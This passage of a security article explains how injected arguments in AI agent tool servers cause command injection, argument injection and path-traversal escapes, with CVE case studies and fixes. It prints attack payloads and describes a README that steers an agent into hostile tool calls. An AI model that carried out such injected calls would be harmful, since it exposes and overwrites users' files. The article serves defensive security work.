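This is a list, and no shell runs on Ana's computer. But `ssh` joins everything after the machine's name with spaces and sends it as one string, and the far end gives that string to a shell with `-c`. For the pattern `install; id #`, the shell on the drive reads:

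```sh
grep -rn install; id # /srv/notes
```

The attacker doesn't need to close a quotation mark, because the list's elements lose their boundaries before they reach the shell. The flaw also affects ordinary searches. Given the pattern `dentist Thursday`, `grep` looks for "dentist" in a file called `Thursday`.

Passing `shlex.quote(pattern)` as the element fixes this call, provided that the drive has a POSIX shell. If the handler also starts `ssh` through a local shell, one round of escaping isn't enough. The local shell removes the quotation marks before `ssh` starts, and the remote shell receives the bare value. The handler then has to escape the value for the remote shell and the complete remote command for the local one:

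```python
remote = f"grep -rn {shlex.quote(pattern)} /srv/notes"
local = f"ssh nas {shlex.quote(remote)}"
```

Libraries can hide the second shell. For example, `Connection.run` in Fabric, a Python library for administering remote machines, takes a command as a string and runs it on the remote machine. Sun and colleagues include it among the sinks they look for.

Unlike `ssh`, `docker exec` and `kubectl exec` pass on an argument list and start the named program directly, inside a container. `["docker", "exec", "box", "grep", "-rn", pattern, "/notes"]` therefore involves no shell. But programmers often want a pipe or a change of folder inside the container, so they write `["docker", "exec", "box", "sh", "-c", line]`, or `["kubectl", "exec", "pod", "--", "sh", "-c", line]` for `kubectl`. A shell in the container then reads `line` and can run a value pasted into it as a command.

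If a handler builds the entire `docker` command as a string, the shell on the user's own machine reads the value first. This happened in node-code-sandbox-mcp, a server that runs JavaScript in a container so that untrusted code stays away from the rest of the computer. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53372* shows how its tool for stopping a container worked:

```js
execSync(`docker rm -f ${container_id}`);
```

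When the container's name was `$(id>/tmp/TEST)`, the shell ran `id` on the host and wrote its output to the host's `/tmp/TEST`. Because the output went to the file, the shell replaced `$(...)` with nothing, and Docker returned an error that `docker rm` requires at least one argument.

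## How can an argument do harm when no shell is involved?

Suppose Ana rewrites her handler so that it starts `grep` directly:

```python
def search_text(pattern, folder):
    done = subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", pattern, folder],
                          capture_output=True, text=True)
    return done.stdout
```

No shell reads the two values now, so `install"; id #` is only an odd search term. But the stranger's README could also lead the model to search for `--version`, and then `grep` receives this list:

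```text
grep
-rn
--version
/home/ana/notes
```

`grep` reads `--version` as one of its own options, prints its name, version number and licence, and exits without opening any notes. The server returns that output to the model as the search result.

An argument can do harm without a shell through argument injection, which escaping the value does not prevent. Chauchefoin, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, showed this with `git status --help` in a conference talk, *Won't you please, please --help me?* (2023). Git receives the same argument list whether the programmer escapes `--help` for a shell or starts Git without one. A version number or help page is useless to an attacker, but other options write files or start programs.

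### How a program recognises its options

The operating system passes a program its arguments without recording which strings the programmer wrote and which came from elsewhere. The program, or a library it uses, then sorts them into options, which change what the program does; option values, such as the `3` in `--unified=3`; and operands, the things the program works on, such as file names.

Options usually begin with a hyphen, but their format otherwise varies between programs. `grep` lets users combine single letters, as in `-rn`, while `find`, which looks for files, uses whole words after one hyphen, as in `-name`. The shell `sh` also has options that begin with a plus sign. Whoever writes a handler therefore has to know the rules of the program that the handler starts.

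A value's position in the argument list offers little protection. The POSIX guidelines put options before operands, but many programs, including GNU `grep`, accept options after operands too. If the model sends `dentist` as the pattern and `--version` as the folder, `grep` still prints its version.

User input can be unsafe even directly after an option that takes a value. Chauchefoin gives an example from sourcehut, a code-hosting service, which ran the version-control program Mercurial (`hg`) with `log -r` followed by a value from the user. Mercurial should have read that value as a revision, but since 2013 it has searched its arguments for `--config` before doing anything else, so it accepted an injected `--config` there.

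Options can also cause trouble without an attacker. If Ana asks which notes mention a temperature of -5, the model may well send `-5` as the pattern, which `grep` treats as an option for five lines of context around each match. With no pattern left, `grep` uses the next element, `/home/ana/notes`, as the pattern. Because no folder is then specified, `grep` searches the working directory, `/home/ana`. Ana gets part of her server's source code instead of the notes she asked for, because the tool description in that code contains the text `/home/ana/notes`.

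### What an injected option can do

Sonar keeps a public list of options that have proved useful to attackers. Sonar's *Argument Injection Vectors* stresses that they are intended features and asks readers not to report them as vulnerabilities. The flaw is in the program that lets an outsider choose them. Four kinds matter most on a developer's machine:

| Effect | Documented option | Ordinary use |
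|---|---|---|
| Write a file | `git diff --output=FILE` | Save a list of differences |
| Read a file | `git diff --no-index FILE1 FILE2` | Compare any two files on disk |
| Load configuration | `hg --config SECTION.NAME=VALUE` | Override a setting for one command |
| Start another program | `find FOLDER -exec PROGRAM ;` | Run a program on each file found |

An argument can expose a file's contents because the server returns the program's output to the model. According to the Git manual, `--no-index` compares two paths, and comparing a private file with an empty one prints the whole private file.

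An option that changes configuration can be as dangerous as one that starts a program, because a setting can change what a command does. Packagist, the main PHP package registry, had such a flaw (CVE-2021-29472). It ran `hg identify` on a user-supplied address, which it escaped correctly for the shell. When the address was `--config=alias.identify=!id`, Mercurial read it as an option, redefined `identify` as the shell command `id`, and ran it. Packagist's developers had earlier fixed a shell injection in a similar command by escaping the address, but an address could still be read as an option.

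A handler that passes a value as one list element limits what an attacker can do. `--no-index` needs two more elements for its paths, and `-exec` needs a program name and a closing semicolon as separate elements. Sonar's guidance on Java code warns about both `-exec` and `-delete` when a program starts `find` with a single outside value. Of the two, only `-delete` works as a single element, but it removes every file that `find` matches.

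The limit is not firm, however. An option such as `--output=` carries its value in the same element, and some programs let several short options share one. In elFinder, a file manager for websites, Chauchefoin and his colleagues could choose the name of a `zip` archive. A name of this form was enough:

```text
-TmTT=$(id>foo)
```

`-T` tells `zip` to test the finished archive, and `-TT` specifies the command to use for the test. elFinder escaped the name for the shell that started `zip`, but `zip` then ran the test command, which included `id`.

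### CVE-2025-68144 in mcp-server-git

mcp-server-git is the Git server among the reference servers for MCP, and Anthropic maintains it. One of its tools, `git_diff`, compares the files in a repository with a branch or commit, which the model names in the argument `target`. Until December 2025, the handler consisted of one line. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reproduces it, shown here without the type declarations:

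```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=DEFAULT_CONTEXT_LINES):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`repo.git.diff` comes from GitPython, a library that starts Git with an argument list and, by default, no shell. The handler has no quotation marks to break out of. But `target` is a separate element, and Git decides how to read it:

| | `target` is `main` | `target` is `--output=/tmp/TEST` |
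|---|---|---|
| Argument list | `git`, `diff`, `--unified=3`, `main` | `git`, `diff`, `--unified=3`, `--output=/tmp/TEST` |
| What Git compares | the current files with the branch `main` | the current files with the versions staged for the next commit |
| Where the differences go | to the server, and so to the model | to `/tmp/TEST` |

In the second case, Git opens `/tmp/TEST` for writing, which erases the file's contents. If the user has no unstaged changes, Git has no differences to write and the file stays empty. Git prints nothing, so the model receives the same output as it would for two identical versions.

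Cyata demonstrated this with `.bashrc`, a settings file that bash reads at startup, and described the effect as deleting arbitrary files, though the file remains and only its contents are lost. The attacker can choose any file the user can write to, inside or outside the repository, but has little control over the new contents, since Git writes either a list of differences or nothing. `--no-index` would have failed here because `target` supplies only one argument.

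The other value in the line, `context_lines`, doesn't have this flaw because the handler attaches it to `--unified=`. A value that began with a hyphen would only be an invalid number of lines.

`git_checkout`, which switches to another branch, also passed its branch name to Git unchecked, according to GCVE's *GHSA-9XWC-HFWC-8W59* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory. Passing an option such as `--force` as the branch name could therefore have discarded a user's uncommitted changes without touching any file outside the repository.

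Version 2025.12.18 fixed both tools. The new `git_diff`, which Glama's *git_diff* reproduces, has two checks before the old line (the error message is shortened here):

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName(target)
repo.rev_parse(target)
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`rev_parse` looks up the value in the repository and raises an error unless it names a real Git reference, such as a branch, a tag or a commit. In almost any repository, this check alone would refuse `--output=/tmp/TEST`. But Git can store a branch as a file inside the `.git` folder, and someone able to write there could create a branch with that name. A comment in the code gives this as the reason for the first check, which rejects values that begin with a hyphen. The first check alone wouldn't limit the tool to what it promises, because `git diff` also accepts file names, and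 most of those don't begin with a hyphen.

The tool's schema still declares `target` as a plain string, so a client can't tell from it which values the server will reject. The server also labels `git_diff` as read-only and non-destructive. That label describes the developer's intent and doesn't restrict the handler, which in its old version could overwrite a file.

Cyata reported the flaw on 6 July 2025, in its second report about the server. Anthropic had marked the first, about other problems, as merely informative. Anthropic accepted the findings in September and committed a fix on 17 December. The CVE covers one of three flaws Cyata found in the server.

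GCVE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates the flaw 6.3 out of 10 (medium) under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates it 7.1 (high) under version 3.1. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cyata attributes the difference to the newer version scoring in finer detail. Both ratings record a serious loss of integrity and no loss of secrecy, but the 4.0 rating counts all the damage as falling on systems other than the vulnerable one.

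### The same option in other servers and libraries

git-mcp-server, the server with the home-made quoting, turned out to have this flaw too. Its maintainer had fixed the shell injection in version 2.1.5, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) records. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) listed versions up to 2.15.3 as open to argument injection. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* traces this to `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, which did not check for a leading hyphen in the names of commits and other Git objects. An attacker could again use `--output=` to write outside the repository.

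This flaw scored 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, and the one in mcp-server-git scored 6.3 under the same version, although the option and its effect are the same. The scorers differed on whether the damage falls on the vulnerable system itself and whether a user has to take part. A team that ranks repairs by score alone would give two nearly identical flaws quite different priorities.

A handler can have such a flaw even when its code shows no command. Before version 3.1.58, three GitPython methods for working with Git's index, the record of what will go into the next commit, passed a caller's string to `git read-tree` without checking it. An attacker could use the option `--index-output` to overwrite any file that the process could write to, according to an August 2026 entry in GCVE's *CWE-88*. A programmer who calls `IndexFile.reset` sees only an ordinary Python method that takes a tree or commit.

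### When a tool accepts options on purpose

Some tools let the model write options deliberately. CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is a framework for agents that carry out security tests. Its tool `find_file` looks for files with the program `find`, and OSV's *GHSA-jfpc-wj3m-qw2m* (2026) gives the handler, shown here without type declarations:

```python
def find_file(file_path, args="", ctf=None):
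    command = f'find {file_path} {args}'
    return run_command(command, ctf=ctf)
```

`run_command` starts a shell, so the value `/tmp; id` for `file_path` runs `id`, just as in Ana's first handler. `args` has a second flaw. It exists so that the model can narrow a search with options such as `-name "*.log"`, but `-exec` is an option of `find` as well. Suppose `file_path` is `/tmp` and `args` is this:

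```text
-maxdepth 0 -exec id \;
```

`-maxdepth 0` restricts the search to `/tmp` itself, and `-exec` makes `find` run `id` once. The backslash stops the shell from treating the semicolon as the end of the command, so `find` receives it as the end of `-exec`.

Now suppose the developer removes the shell. To keep `args` working, the new handler has to split it into separate elements, for which Python provides `shlex.split`:

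```python
subprocess.run(["find", file_path, *shlex.split(args)])
```

`find` then receives this list:

```text
find
/tmp
-maxdepth
0
-exec
id
;
```

The value `/tmp; id` is now harmless, because `find` treats it as the name of a folder that doesn't exist. But if `args` contains `-exec id \;`, `find` still runs `id`, without a shell. The developer could pass `args` as a single argument. `find` would then reject `-exec id \;` as an unknown option, but it would also reject `-name "*.log"`, making the parameter nearly useless.

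The problem is the parameter itself, which lets the model use every option that `find` has. A safer tool would have separate parameters for what a search needs, such as a name and a file type, and the handler would choose the options. OSV lists the CAI flaw only under CWE-78, command injection, although the advisory's title also mentions argument injection. A developer who relied on that category might remove the shell and think the flaw was fixed.

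The flaw affects every release up to 0.5.10. When GitHub published the advisory in January 2026, the fix was in the source code but not yet in the package that users install. More generally, researchers have misused commands that agents approve in advance, by adding options to them.

### A flaw older than its name

MITRE added argument injection to its Common Weakness Enumeration in 2006. The classic example in the entry, *CWE-88*, is the value `-froot`, which one program passes to another. The second program reads it as the option `-f` and runs as root, the administrator. The Telnet service in Solaris 10 and 11 later had a similar flaw, which let remote attackers log in to some accounts without authentication.

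Several early cases involved browsers and mail programs. A browser would open a Telnet link by starting the Telnet program with text from the link, so a web page's author could set Telnet options on a visitor's machine, including one that wrote a log file. The browser passed on a stranger's text, much as Ana's agent does.

PHP's function for sending mail has a parameter for passing extra options to the mail program, and this parameter has repeatedly caused security problems. In 2001, attackers could put shell characters in it. In 2016, the problem was in PHPMailer, a library that built the parameter from the sender's address. PHPMailer checked that the address was valid, but a valid email address can contain spaces and quotation marks. Attackers could therefore put the options `-o` and `-X` inside a valid address, which let them write files and run programs.

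Even a much stricter check can let through an argument that starts with a hyphen. In a teaching example, MITRE describes a program that runs `ls -l` on a filename and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in that name. This prevents both command injection and path traversal. But the check also accepts `-aR`, which `ls` reads as options, so it lists the whole directory tree.

Chauchefoin told his audience that "there's an argument injection waiting behind all command injections". Packagist and git-mcp-server both fit this pattern, but not every case does, because some programs have no option worth injecting. In 2023 he found no mention of the problem in the documentation of the relevant functions in Node.js, Python, Rust or Go, and in PHP's documentation he found it only in a reader's comment.

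MITRE's entry on argument injection could also mislead readers. MITRE defines the flaw as a failure to separate the arguments within a command string, and rates passing them as a list as a highly effective remedy. A list stops one value from turning into several arguments, but `git_diff` already used a list, and a value starting with a hyphen could still be read as an option. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE suggests rejecting values with a leading hyphen or putting the end-of-options marker `--` before the value, which are measures that address the flaw in `git_diff`.

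## How does a file path leave the folder it was meant to stay in?

Even if Ana stops search terms from running as commands or acting as options, her tool still accepts any folder. If the stranger's README led the model to send `/home/ana/.ssh`, `grep` would search Ana's login keys, and the server would return every matching line. The operating system would allow this because it checks only whether the user `ana` may read those files.

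A server can compare the requested path with the permitted one before opening anything. This check is hard to get right because many different strings lead to the same file, and a string that begins with `/home/ana/notes` can lead outside that folder.

### How the operating system finds a file

An absolute path starts at the top of the file system, which Linux and macOS write as `/`. A relative path, such as `notes/health.md`, starts at the process's working directory, so its meaning depends on where the client started the server. From there the system works through the path one name at a time:

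- An ordinary name leads to the entry with that name in the current folder.
- A single dot stays in the current folder, and `..` moves to its parent.
- A symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another file or folder, sends the system to the path stored in the link.

Ana's server has the working directory `/home/ana`. Suppose her notes folder also contains a link named `archive`, which points to `/mnt/nas/notes-2019` on her network drive. Four values of `folder` then lead to these places:

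| Value of `folder` | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| `notes` | `/home/ana/notes` |
| `/home/ana/notes/../.ssh` | `/home/ana/.ssh` |
| `/home/ana/notes/archive` | `/mnt/nas/notes-2019` |
| `/home/ana/notes/archive/..` | `/mnt/nas` |

In the last result, the system has already followed the `archive` link when it reaches `..`, so it moves to the parent of the link's target. This surprises many programmers because, in the text of the path, `archive/..` seems to cancel out and leave `/home/ana/notes`.

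Programming languages have functions for both readings. Python's `os.path.normpath` and Node.js's `path.resolve` simplify the path as text, without reading the disk, and would return `/home/ana/notes`. Python's `os.path.realpath` and `realpath` in Node.js's `fs/promises` module follow the links and return `/mnt/nas`.

### No check

Some servers accept any file path they are given. mcp-atlassian connects agents to Confluence, a system for shared documents, and has a tool that downloads attachments. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27825* (2026), the tool saved each attachment to the path in its `download_path` argument, without restricting the folder. Anyone who could upload an attachment and influence the tool call could choose where a new file was saved and what it contained, which can be enough to run a program. The vulnerability had a severity score of 9 out of 10 and was fixed in version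 0.17.0.

A missing check can also come from a wrong assumption about a library. The `git_add` tool in mcp-server-git marks files for inclusion in the next commit. It passed their paths to GitPython's `repo.index.add`, which did not check that relative paths stayed inside the repository. A path with enough `../` steps could so add a private file from elsewhere on the disk to the repository's index. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) warns that a later commit and push could send the file to another machine.

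Version 2026.1.14 instead calls `repo.git.add`, which runs the Git program, and Git rejects paths outside the repository. A handler that runs Git this way also has to guard against file names that begin with a hyphen.

This mistake still occurs. In September 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86439* (2026) reported that the tools in versions of knowns before 0.30.0 did not validate paths, so attackers could read, create, overwrite and delete files outside the project folder.

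### Checking before normalising

Ana might start with a check like this:

```python
BASE = "/home/ana/notes"

if not folder.startswith(BASE):
    raise ValueError("folder is outside the notes")
```

It refuses `/home/ana/.ssh`. But it accepts `/home/ana/notes/../.ssh`, which begins with the right characters, and `grep` then searches the same keys as before.

Programmers often respond by deleting `../` from the value. If the code goes through the text only once, `/home/ana/notes/....//.ssh` still leads out of the folder, because removing the `../` in the middle of `....//` leaves a new `../`. Refusing every value that contains two dots in a row is stricter, but it also refuses a harmless folder called `drafts..old` and doesn't block absolute paths or links.

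A better check normalises the path, converting it to a standard form, and compares the result. `os.path.abspath` makes a path absolute and removes `..` from the text, so the dangerous value becomes `/home/ana/.ssh` and fails the check.

The path must not change after that comparison. In a URL, `%2e` stands for a dot. If a server accepts file URLs and decodes them only after the comparison, `%2e%2e` passes the check and then becomes `..`. A tilde causes a similar problem. The operating system treats `~` as an ordinary name, but shells and some libraries replace it with the user's home folder, so a path such as `~/.ssh` can look relative during the check and later lead to the home folder.

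### Joining a path to a base

A programmer may instead let the model send only the part below the notes folder, such as `2026/health`, and put the base in front of it. Many would expect the result to lie below the base, but common joining functions don't guarantee that:

| Call | Second part is `/home/ana/.ssh` | Second part is `../.ssh` |
|---|---|---|
| Python: `os.path.join(BASE, part)` | `/home/ana/.ssh` | `/home/ana/notes/../.ssh` |
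| Python: `Path(BASE) / part` | `/home/ana/.ssh` | `/home/ana/notes/../.ssh` |
| Node.js: `path.resolve(BASE, part)` | `/home/ana/.ssh` | `/home/ana/.ssh` |
| Node.js: `path.join(BASE, part)` | `/home/ana/notes/home/ana/.ssh` | `/home/ana/.ssh` |

The first three calls discard the base if the second part is absolute. This is deliberate, since it matches how paths work in a terminal, where a relative path starts from the current folder and an absolute path ignores it. `path.join` keeps the base, but `..` can still lead outside it, so the joined path needs the same check as any other.

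The official MCP library for Python now includes `safe_join`, which joins a path to a base folder and checks the result in one step, though developers still have to call it themselves. The function raises an error if the resolved path lies outside the base, according to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*.

### The Filesystem MCP Server

The Filesystem MCP Server, which, like mcp-server-git, is one of Anthropic's reference servers, contained two further mistakes. It reads, writes, moves and lists files for an agent. The user names the permitted folders when the client starts the server, and a function called `validatePath` is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, showed two ways to bypass that function.

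CVE-2025-53110 requires only a separate folder whose path begins with the path of a permitted one. `validatePath` normalised the requested path correctly, then used JavaScript's `startsWith` to compare it with each permitted folder. If the user permitted `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the function also accepted the neighbouring folder `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. Ana's check has the same flaw, so `search_text` would search her folder `/home/ana/notes-private` because its path begins with `/home/ana/notes`. Normalising that path makes no difference because it contains nothing to simplify.

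Johann Rehberger found this flaw independently while reading the source code. His post on the blog Embrace The Red, *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, gives the example of a user who shares `/mnt/finance/data` and unknowingly also shares `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. Names like these are common because people often copy a folder and add a word to the end of its name.

However, an attacker has to guess the added word, because the server would refuse to list `/mnt/finance`. That path is shorter than the permitted one, so it can't begin with it. The permitted path is easy to learn because one of the server's tools lists the permitted folders.

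The fix is to compare whole file and folder names instead of individual characters. A path is inside the folder if it equals the folder's path or begins with that path followed by a separator, here `/`. Python's `os.path.commonpath` compares whole names, but the similarly named `os.path.commonprefix` compares characters and has the same flaw.

### How an error handler approved the link

CVE-2025-53109 is in the second half of `validatePath`, which was meant to deal with symbolic links. Beber published the whole function. It appears here without type declarations and with shorter error messages, and `inside(p)` stands for the `startsWith` comparison, which the original writes out each time:

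```js
async function validatePath(requestedPath) {
  const expandedPath = expandHome(requestedPath);             // 1
  const absolute = path.resolve(process.cwd(), expandedPath); // 2
  if (!inside(normalizePath(absolute)))                       // 3
    throw new Error("Access denied");
  try {
    const realPath = await fs.realpath(absolute);             // 4
    if (!inside(normalizePath(realPath)))                     // 5
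      throw new Error("Access denied");
    return realPath;                                          // 6
  } catch (error) {
    const parentDir = path.dirname(absolute);                 // 7
    try {
      const realParent = await fs.realpath(parentDir);        // 8
      if (!inside(normalizePath(realParent)))                 // 9
        throw new Error("Access denied");
      return absolute;                                        // 10
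    } catch {
      throw new Error("Parent directory does not exist");     // 11
    }
  }
}
```

Line 1 replaces a leading tilde with the home folder. Line 2 makes the path absolute, starting from the working directory if necessary, and removes `..`. Line 3 makes the comparison that CVE-2025-53110 bypasses. Line 4 follows any links to the real location. Line 5 compares that location with the permitted folders, and line 6 returns it for the server to open.

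The `catch` block exists because of new files. An agent that wants to create `todo.md` has to name a file that isn't there yet, and `fs.realpath` raises an error for a missing file. Lines 7 to 9 therefore check the folder that will contain the file, and line 10 approves the path. But `catch` receives every error raised inside `try`, including the refusal in line 5. Suppose the permitted folder contains a link called `test` that points to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may act as administrator:

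| Line | New file `/private/tmp/allow_dir/todo.md` | Link `/private/tmp/allow_dir/test` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The path passes | The path passes |
| 4 | `realpath` raises an error, as the file is missing | `realpath` finds the real location of `/etc/sudoers` |
| 5 | Node.js skips this line | The location is outside, so the code raises an error |
| 7 | The parent is `/private/tmp/allow_dir` | The parent is `/private/tmp/allow_dir` |
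| 9 | The parent passes | The parent passes |
| 10 | The function returns the path | The function returns the path |

In the second case, the server opens the returned path, and the operating system follows the link to `/etc/sudoers`. The function had correctly rejected the path in line 5, but then handled the rejection as if the file were new.

The inner `catch` has the same fault. If line 9 rejects a parent folder, line 11 catches that error and replaces it with a "folder doesn't exist" error. The only harm is a misleading message, because line 11 still rejects the request.

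The attack works only if the link is the last name in the path, so an attacker needs a separate link for each file. If `link` points to the folder `/etc`, a request for `link/hosts` fails because its parent resolves to `/etc`, which is outside the permitted folder. Beber's description of reading and writing "anywhere on disk" leaves out this limit in the code.

A filesystem server written in Go, which Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* reproduces, handles the error more carefully. It checks the parent folder only if the error means that the file does not exist, and refuses the request on any other error. This can still leave a gap when a link points to a file that does not exist yet, because resolving the link produces the same error. The link's parent folder passes the check, and an ordinary write through the link creates the file outside the permitted folder.

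### Who has to create the link?

The two flaws require different things of an attacker:

| | CVE-2025-53110 | CVE-2025-53109 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Comparison by character (CWE-22) | Mishandled link check (CWE-59) |
| Files within reach | Those whose path begins with a permitted folder's path | Any that the server's user can open |
| What must exist first | A folder or file with a matching name | A symbolic link to the chosen file |
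| Is an injected tool argument enough? | Yes | Only if the link is already there |

In Beber's demonstration, the attacker had an account on the same Mac, called `weak_user`. Any user can create folders in `/private/tmp`, so `weak_user` was able to create `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil` and put the link inside it. Claude was running for a more privileged user, so it could read `/etc/sudoers`, which `weak_user` could not. The demonstration used both flaws, because the link was in a sibling folder that passed the `startsWith` check. If the link is in the permitted folder itself, the attack needs only the second flaw.

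A stranger who has only written a README has no such account, and none of the 14 tools in a later copy of the server on Glama creates a link. But a link can arrive inside a downloaded project. Git stores links in repositories and normally recreates them on Linux and macOS, and archive files can contain them too. If Ana puts a stranger's project containing a link in a permitted folder, the project's README could lead the model to open the file the link points to. An agent that also has a terminal tool could create the link itself, though it could usually open the file directly through the terminal.

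Beber warns of complete takeover of the machine, but that would require the server to run as administrator. He also noticed that Claude rechecked the list of permitted folders and said it had been somewhere it shouldn't have and might have found a vulnerability, but only after it had read the folder.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May. Rehberger sent his report on 1 June and learned that Anthropic was already working on the problem. Anthropic released the fix on 1 July in version 2025.7.1. OSV's records differ on older versions. *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) lists releases before 0.6.3 as vulnerable, while *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 as the first safe release. Installing 2025.7.1 or later avoids this uncertainty. In July 2026, Anthropic's own extension for Claude used version 2026.7.4, according to Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026).

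Both flaws scored 7.3 out of 10, even though one reaches a few neighbouring folders and the other reaches any file the user can open. The second flaw depends on a condition that is harder to meet, but despite the equal scores, the risk is rather different for a user who downloads other people's projects every day than for one who never does.

### Servers that never look at links

The official server tried to check links, but @sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp, a separate project, did not. Its function `resolvePath` checked only the text of the path, and `fs.readFile` then followed any link when it opened the file. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this flaw in version 0.5.8. An attacker again needs a suitable link inside the permitted folder.

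Whether a link is followed also depends on the program that encounters it. GNU `grep -r` follows a link named on its command line but skips links it finds while searching a folder. A search of `/home/ana/notes` would therefore skip the link `archive`, while a search of `/home/ana/notes/archive` would follow it to the network drive. With `-R`, both searches would follow the link, so changing that one letter could give the model access to every linked folder.

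Resolving links can also make a server reject files it should allow. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a user permits `/tmp/notes` and the server resolves only the requested path, the result begins with `/private/tmp/notes` and doesn't match the permitted folder. The repaired official server avoids this by also resolving the permitted folders when it starts.

### Checking one form and opening another

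Suppose Ana now resolves links and compares whole names:

```python
BASE = os.path.realpath("/home/ana/notes")

real = os.path.realpath(folder)
if os.path.commonpath([BASE, real]) != BASE:
    raise ValueError("folder is outside the notes")
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", pattern, folder])
```

The check is sound, but it examines `real` while `grep` receives `folder`. If the client starts the server in `/home/ana/notes` and `folder` is `--version`, `realpath` treats the value as a relative path and returns `/home/ana/notes/--version`. That path is inside the permitted folder, so it passes the check even if no such file exists. `grep` then treats the original value as an option and prints its version number. Passing `real` to `grep` prevents this because an absolute path never begins with a hyphen. It also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the opportunity for someone to replace a folder with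 a link between the check and the search.

Line 10 of `validatePath` also contains this mistake. The function checks the parent folder but returns the unresolved path, which the operating system then resolves to a location the function never checked.

AWS's API MCP Server runs commands of the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program for its cloud services. By default, the server restricts file access to one working directory, and a stricter setting, `no-access`, is supposed to block all local file paths. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) reports that an attacker could bypass both restrictions. The AWS CLI has a shorthand notation for parameters with several parts, in which a value can begin with `file://` to stand for a file's contents. Snyk's *Improper Protection of Alternate Path* (2026) explains that the server's shorthand parser accepted such values and read the files they named.

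The client, and potentially the model, could then read the contents. AWS fixed this in version 1.3.9 and offered no workaround for versions from 0.2.14 onwards. Varonis, whose researchers reported the problem, found a similar flaw in the server that AWS hosts. That flaw exposed files on the hosting machine rather than the user's.

### Windows and macOS

Windows accepts several kinds of path that a check written on Linux may not anticipate:

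| Form | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Backslash as separator | `..\.ssh` | `.ssh` in the parent folder |
| Path without a drive | `\Users\ana\.ssh` | A path from the top of the current drive |
| Drive without a separator | `D:old` | `old` in drive D's current folder |
| Network path | `\\nas\notes` | A shared folder on another machine |
| Extended path | `\\?\C:\Users\ana` | `C:\Users\ana`, with most normalisation switched off |
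| Short name | `SSH~1` | Usually `.ssh`, if the drive keeps short names |
| Alternate stream | `health.md:draft` | A second set of contents attached to `health.md` |

On Windows, `D:old` is a relative path, so a server that refuses only absolute paths would accept it. If the server then joins it to a base folder on drive C, Python's `os.path.join` discards the base, and the resulting path is on drive D.

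Windows can give a folder with a long name a second, short name, a holdover from when names were limited to eight characters and a three-character extension. Both names lead to the same folder. Short names cause the most trouble for a denylist, since a server that refuses any path containing `.ssh` would accept `SSH~1`. An allowlist based on resolved paths is much less exposed, because resolving the short name normally gives the long one.

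An alternate stream remains part of its file, so it does not by itself lead out of a folder. But naming a stream can defeat a check on the file's type, because the path `notes.py::$DATA` refers to the ordinary contents of `notes.py` but doesn't end in `.py`.

When a tool server resolves a network path such as `\\nas\notes` to check whether it is inside the allowed folder, Windows may contact that machine and try to log in with the user's credentials. If an attacker controls the machine, the login attempt happens before the server has compared the path with the allowed folder. It is therefore safer to reject unwanted network paths based on their text, then resolve only the paths that remain.

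A legitimate network folder can also fail a check. Users often assign a drive letter to a shared folder. If `Y:` stands for `\\nas\notes`, resolving `Y:\health` may give `\\nas\notes\health`. If the server stores the permitted folder in one form and compares requests in the other, it refuses all of them. A user who can't get past this error may well permit a whole drive instead.

Windows and macOS normally treat `Notes` and `notes` as the same name, while Linux treats them as different. On a Mac, a case-sensitive check against a list of allowed folders may refuse a permitted folder because the model changed a capital letter, which is annoying but safe. The same check is unsafe for a denylist, because `.SSH` passes a check for `.ssh` and opens the same folder. Converting everything to lower case solves this on most Macs and Windows machines, but on Linux it could allow access to `/home/ana/Notes`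 when Ana shared only `/home/ana/notes`, which is a different folder.

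## What is different on Windows?

On Linux and macOS, when a handler starts a program with a list of arguments, the operating system delivers the list unchanged. On Windows, the function that starts a process, `CreateProcess`, takes a single string of at most 32,767 characters, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*, and the new program splits that string into arguments. Python's `subprocess.run` and Node.js's `execFile` also accept a list on Windows, but they join its elements into a string first. The program receives the right arguments only if it splits the string by the same rules the library used to join it.

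### Joining and splitting

Most programs use the rules of Microsoft's C runtime, the library that C programs are normally built with. Microsoft's *Parsing C command-line arguments* lists them, and four matter here:

- Spaces and tabs separate arguments, except between double quotation marks.
- A backslash directly before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the argument.
- Two backslashes before a quotation mark stand for one backslash, and the mark keeps its usual meaning.
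- Anywhere else, a backslash is an ordinary character.

Suppose Ana has moved to Windows and searches her notes for an old floppy disk label, `3.5" disk A:\`. The value contains spaces, a quotation mark and a backslash at the end, and a library could write it into the string in several ways:

| Method | Text in the string | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the value as it is | `3.5" disk A:\` | One argument, `3.5 disk A:\` plus the rest of the line |
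| Put quotation marks around it | `"3.5" disk A:\"` | Three arguments: `3.5`, `disk` and `A:"` |
| Follow the rules | `"3.5\" disk A:\\"` | One argument, `3.5" disk A:\` |

Python and Node.js use the third method, but some of Microsoft's own functions use the first. Microsoft's 2011 article *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* gives an example that passes two values, `argument 1` and `argument 2`, to the C function `_spawnlp`. The new program receives four values.

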